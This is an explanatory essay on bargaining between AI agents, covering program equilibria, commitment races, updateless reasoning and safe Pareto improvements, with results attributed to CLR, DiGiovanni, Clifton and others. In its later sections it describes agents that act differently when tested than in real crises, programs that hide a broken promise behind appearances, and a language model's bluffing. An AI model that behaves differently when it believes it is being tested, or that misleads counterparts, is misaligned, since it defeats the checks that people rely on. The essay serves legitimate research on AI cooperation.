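Later programs look at what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. One program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its behavior against a copy of itself is hard to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues recount a surprising result by Critch and others, who used Löb's theorem from mathematical logic to show that two copies cooperate if the program may search for long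 enough proofs. No opponent can exploit the program by defecting while it cooperates, because the proof system proves only true statements.

A program can also simulate its opponent. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating such cases as a default move, such as defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids the problem by cooperating without a simulation with a small probability and simulating the other program the rest of the time. If that probability is 5%, two such programs go through about 20 nested runs on average before one stops.

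### Too many equilibria

None of these programs determines which deal the two sides will reach. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), the program equilibria of a game include every outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the crisis, each side can guarantee itself 0.4. Both could therefore submit a program that gives A 0.42 when run against a copy of itself, or one that gives A 0.58, and neither side would gain by changing only its own program. War is also an equilibrium, because if one side's program always fights, the other side can't avoid war by changing its own.

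In the single-offer game, subgame perfection narrowed the possibilities by ruling out threats that B would not want to carry out, but programs make those threats possible again. If A submits the program that gives A 0.58 and B submits the one that gives A 0.42, the programs are not identical, so A and B fight.

Programs can clash even if their owners choose them carefully. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

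| Time chosen | First side gets | Second side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each side thinks the other will probably submit a program that picks its own side's favourite slot but switches if the opposing program never changes its pick. The best reply is a program that always picks its own side's favourite, so both sides submit one. The programs pick different slots, and the meeting doesn't happen. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help, because neither program was written to respond to it.

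### The commitment race

The sides could instead choose their programs at different times, so that one could respond to the other, but each would then want to go first. If A fixes a demand of 0.55 and B finds out before choosing, B does best to take 0.45, and the roles reverse if B goes first. In this situation, called a commitment race, each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has done, but they fight if both do.

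The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes such a case in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each build a successor that will demand 60% of a resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

Whether a side should race to commit depends on how likely the other side is to commit at the same moment. Suppose that if neither side commits, they split the good evenly and each gets 0.5. If only one commits, it gets 0.55 and the other gets 0.45. If both commit, each gets 0.4. Committing is then better if the chance that the other side commits is below one half.

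A more destructive war can make both sides less careful. If war were worth only 0.1 to each side, the first to commit could demand 0.85, because the other would rather have 0.15 than fight. Committing would then be better unless the other side was more than 87.5% likely to commit too. War would be worse for both, but the gain from committing first would have grown by more.

A side could try to make its commitment safer by promising to back down if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the other side then has a reason to make a high demand, if it can see that the commitment will give way to one.

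### Why being updateless does not end the race

Updateless agents may seem to have no reason to race, since information can't hurt them. An updateless B could learn that A is rigid and still insist on 0.55.

But B still has to decide whether its demand should depend on A's. If B will settle for 0.45 when it finds that A is rigid, A has a reason to be rigid. If B will insist on its demand regardless, the two fight whenever A does the same. No policy avoids both risks against every possible A, so B has to choose based on its initial beliefs.

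Agents with different initial beliefs will choose differently. In the earlier table, a B that starts out thinking A is 50% likely to be adaptable insists on 0.55, while a B that puts the chance at 20% accepts 0.45. Updateless decision theory doesn't determine which of these beliefs to start with. If both sides start out optimistic, they fight, even if each learns beforehand that the other is rigid. Agents that updated on this information would each prefer to give way.

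Defenders of updatelessness can correctly reply that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of responding to new evidence whenever that looks best, so by its own initial beliefs it never does worse than an agent that updates. But those beliefs may be badly wrong, especially if the agent formed them before thinking much about whom it would face.

Another reply is that capable agents would find ways to make bullying unprofitable. Suppose B considers an even split fair. If A offers only 0.45, B could accept with probability 0.6 and otherwise fight. A would then average 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get by offering half. If A knew B's policy, it would offer half, and B would never have to fight.

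This is more promising than always refusing, because an A that misjudges B still gets a deal most of the time. But A has to learn about B's policy before committing to its own, and the two sides have to agree on what is fair. If A sincerely thinks it deserves 0.55 and will risk war for it, the two will sometimes fight over the 0.05 that both claim.

A third reply is that if A and B reason in the same way, each can expect the other to make the same choice. If both insist on 0.55, they go to war and get 0.4 each, whereas settling for half gives them 0.5 each, so both settle. Functional decision theory recommends settling against an exact copy. But two agents that follow the same decision theory might still have different evidence or model the dispute differently, and in the single-offer game they face different decisions, because A proposes and B responds.

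These replies show that policy-level reasoners can avoid a race if they start out with suitable beliefs. An agent that initially thinks it is safe to learn more about its opponent will do so before it commits. Whether AI agents would start out with such beliefs may depend on their training, and two separately developed systems would not necessarily both have them.

### A model that does not assume equilibrium

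DiGiovanni builds a model of AI bargaining around this problem. It has two phases, divided by the first moment when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. The timing of that moment depends on when the agents choose their programs and how long they take to verify them, not on an outside deadline.

In the first phase, an agent can commit itself to a program or rule some programs out. It can also open or close a channel for learning about the other agent's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new ways to commit. In the second phase, the programs bargain. If their demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. Otherwise, each agent does what its program prescribes for a failed negotiation, which may mean leaving the resource alone or fighting.

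The channels matter because an agent may benefit from not knowing something. Suppose A would commit to a high demand only if it expected B to find out and give way. B can remove A's reason to commit by closing its channel until it has made its own commitment. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because A might do the same.

Looking at the other agent's program can leave an agent worse off. In an updated version of the model, DiGiovanni lets programs respond to whether the other agent looked before submitting its own. A could then submit a program that demands 0.55 if B looked and 0.5 if it didn't. If B looked, it would be sure of avoiding war but would get only 0.45. If it didn't look, it could get 0.5 by correctly guessing that A would demand only half.

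Tennenholtz's approach shows which pairs of programs would be stable if both players had somehow arrived at them. DiGiovanni studies agents that choose under uncertainty, and doesn't assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium or even have accurate beliefs about each other.

He assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. These assumptions rule out Fearon's two main explanations of war, yet the agents in the model can still fight. They also make the model less realistic, as does leaving out reputation and the decisions of human developers. Because the model doesn't assume equilibrium, it can't predict how often agents would clash without further assumptions about what they would believe about each other.

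### When capable agents would still fight

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks more broadly why highly capable AI systems that maximize expected utility might fight. They could have private information or be unable to commit to a deal, as in Fearon's account. Clifton adds miscoordination, which includes the incompatible demands in the single-offer game.

Greater ability could help with the first two problems. An agent could let its rival inspect a copy of it, or the two could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. They could also arrange to reveal secrets safely. Suppose a country's strength depends on a secret weapon, and the country would be vulnerable if its rival learned how the weapon worked. The country could agree to reveal its strength only if the rival committed not to misuse the information. The two could then replace the war with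 a lottery that gave each side the same odds of winning as the war would.

Clifton gives three reasons why capable agents might not manage this. Designing a more transparent successor may take so long that an agent falls behind its rivals. AI systems may become able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other or make binding commitments. And even very advanced agents may be too complex for anyone to find out how willing they are to fight without running resource-intensive simulations.

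Agents can still miscoordinate even if they overcome all these obstacles. With good enough commitments and no private information, a peaceful equilibrium exists in any dispute where both sides can do better than war. But agents may not reach it, because each has to commit without being sure what the other will commit to. Clifton also warns that partial progress could make things worse. If threats become somewhat more credible, agents may make more of them and end up carrying more out.

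Some agents might not regard war as costly. A spiteful agent, for example, values its rival's losses. If this raised the value of war to A from 0.4 to 0.5, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.4–0.6 to 0.5–0.6, leaving less room for error. Clifton thinks agents that see no cost in fighting are unlikely, but that milder forms of such preferences could arise in training, for instance if developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents.

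### Settling a clash without a war

Agents that can't be sure of making compatible demands might still agree on a less harmful way to settle a clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were.

In the single-offer game, A and B could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will hold a lottery for the whole good instead of fighting. Each would win with probability 0.5, as in a war, but nothing would be destroyed, so a clash would be worth 0.5 to each side instead of 0.4. They could agree to this without agreeing on a fair division.

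Agents that can commit to policies could make this agreement, but two agents that reason by backward induction and cannot bind themselves could not, because the loser of the lottery would fight, as in Powell's case of an indivisible good.

But making a clash less damaging can lead both sides to demand more. If a clash is worth 0.5, nobody has a reason to accept 0.45, so agents that used to give way will now insist. Suppose B was 80% sure that A would give way, leaving B with 0.55. Without the lottery, B expected to get 0.52. If the lottery makes A insist, B will get only 0.5, so B refuses to take part.

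In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a way around this. In their example, two countries both want a desert with oil reserves, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A clash between two armies would mean a devastating war. The countries therefore tell their commissions to send a leader without an army, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then have the same reasons as before to press a demand or give way, but if both press their demands, no one gets hurt.

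In the lottery, this means A and B would hand the bargaining to representatives who value a clash at 0.4, although it is really worth 0.5. An A that would have given way before would still do so. B would then expect 0.54 instead of 0.52, so it would gain by taking part.

Both sides have to give these instructions, and each has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because if only one country left its army at home, the other could invade. The argument also assumes that the commissions would play the new game as they would have played the original, because the two games have the same structure. This is plausible for representatives who care only about the payoffs they are given. It is less certain for language models, since rewording the instructions changed how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed even though the payoffs were the same.

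DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs instead of representatives with altered aims. Each side writes a default program and adds a procedure for renegotiating. The combined program first checks whether the other side's program has one too. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If they would clash and both sides propose the same improvement, the programs adopt it. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The procedure doesn't change what a given default demands, but the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a side might write a more demanding default in the first place because it expects renegotiation to make a clash less damaging.

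DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side would be willing to add the procedure if it was certain that the other wouldn't punish it for doing so. They find this assumption plausible because a program gains little by treating renegotiators more harshly if doing so rules out a better deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more cautious because an opponent might respond only to a rough signal, such as whether a program renegotiates at all, and demand more from any program that does.

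The two sides might also propose different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each side name a set of outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose an outcome in both sets. With some further assumptions, this guarantees each side at least the payoff from its worst efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each side instead of 0.

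The guarantee helps much less in the single-offer game. Giving the whole good to A is efficient, because any other division would make A worse off, so B is guaranteed only 0, less than the 0.4 it can get by fighting. The guarantee would help only if war were worse than complete surrender, as a nuclear war might be. If war would be less destructive than that, the two sides would still have to agree on a specific substitute, such as the lottery.

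### What each side has to be able to check

All of these arrangements require each side to know something about how the other will behave. Program equilibrium requires the most, because each program has to read the other's code, and that code has to be what actually runs.

Suppose this fails, and each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that pure program equilibria can then produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. In the preventive war example, B could submit a program that appeared to keep its promise of 0.4 but would offer less in the second period. A would know this and attack.

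Testing an agent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If A checks how B's program responds to a set of practice disputes, B can submit a program that behaves well in practice and differently in a real crisis. As Duclaux and colleagues note, testing works only if the program can't distinguish a test from a real crisis.

Some commitments are easier to check because a breach becomes visible once the game is over. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) designs safe Pareto improvements that use only such commitments. In its example, two countries dispute a sea route, and each can press its claim with its navy or with an announcement. Instead of acting, each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers at the same time, then carry out the plan they agreed on beforehand for that combination.

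If both have written "navy", a random draw decides whether they really go to war or share control. Sauerberg and Oesterheld set the chance of war at 5/8. Their formula for making the paper game match the original implies 1/2, but either chance is better for both countries than certain war. Anyone can see whether the countries followed the plan without inspecting how they made their decisions. By contrast, Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal requires each country to verify that the other's representatives have the altered aims, which may be impossible if the representatives are people.

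Detecting a breach helps only if someone can punish it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest punishing breaches through courts or damage to reputation. But no court can reliably enforce agreements between states, and a country that has just lost a war may gain little from its rival's loss of reputation.

Observing an agent's behavior also can't show what it would have done in other circumstances. To accept the lottery, B needs to know that A would not have demanded less if B had stayed out of the lottery, but B will see only one of the two demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies this knowledge as a major requirement of the renegotiation programs and is looking for versions that don't need it.

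When A can't verify B's policy, the outcome depends on whether B knows this. If B knows that its policy can't influence A's offer, it has no reason to refuse 0.5. If B overestimates how well A can read its policy, it may insist on 0.55 and end up fighting when A offers 0.5.

Better verification would make threats as well as promises easier to believe, so it wouldn't make every conflict less likely. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency could make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible. If A could inspect B's policy, B could prove that it would keep its promise in the preventive war example, and A would not attack. But B could also prove that it would fight rather than accept an even split, and if A had already committed to offering no more than half, the proof would come too late to prevent a war.
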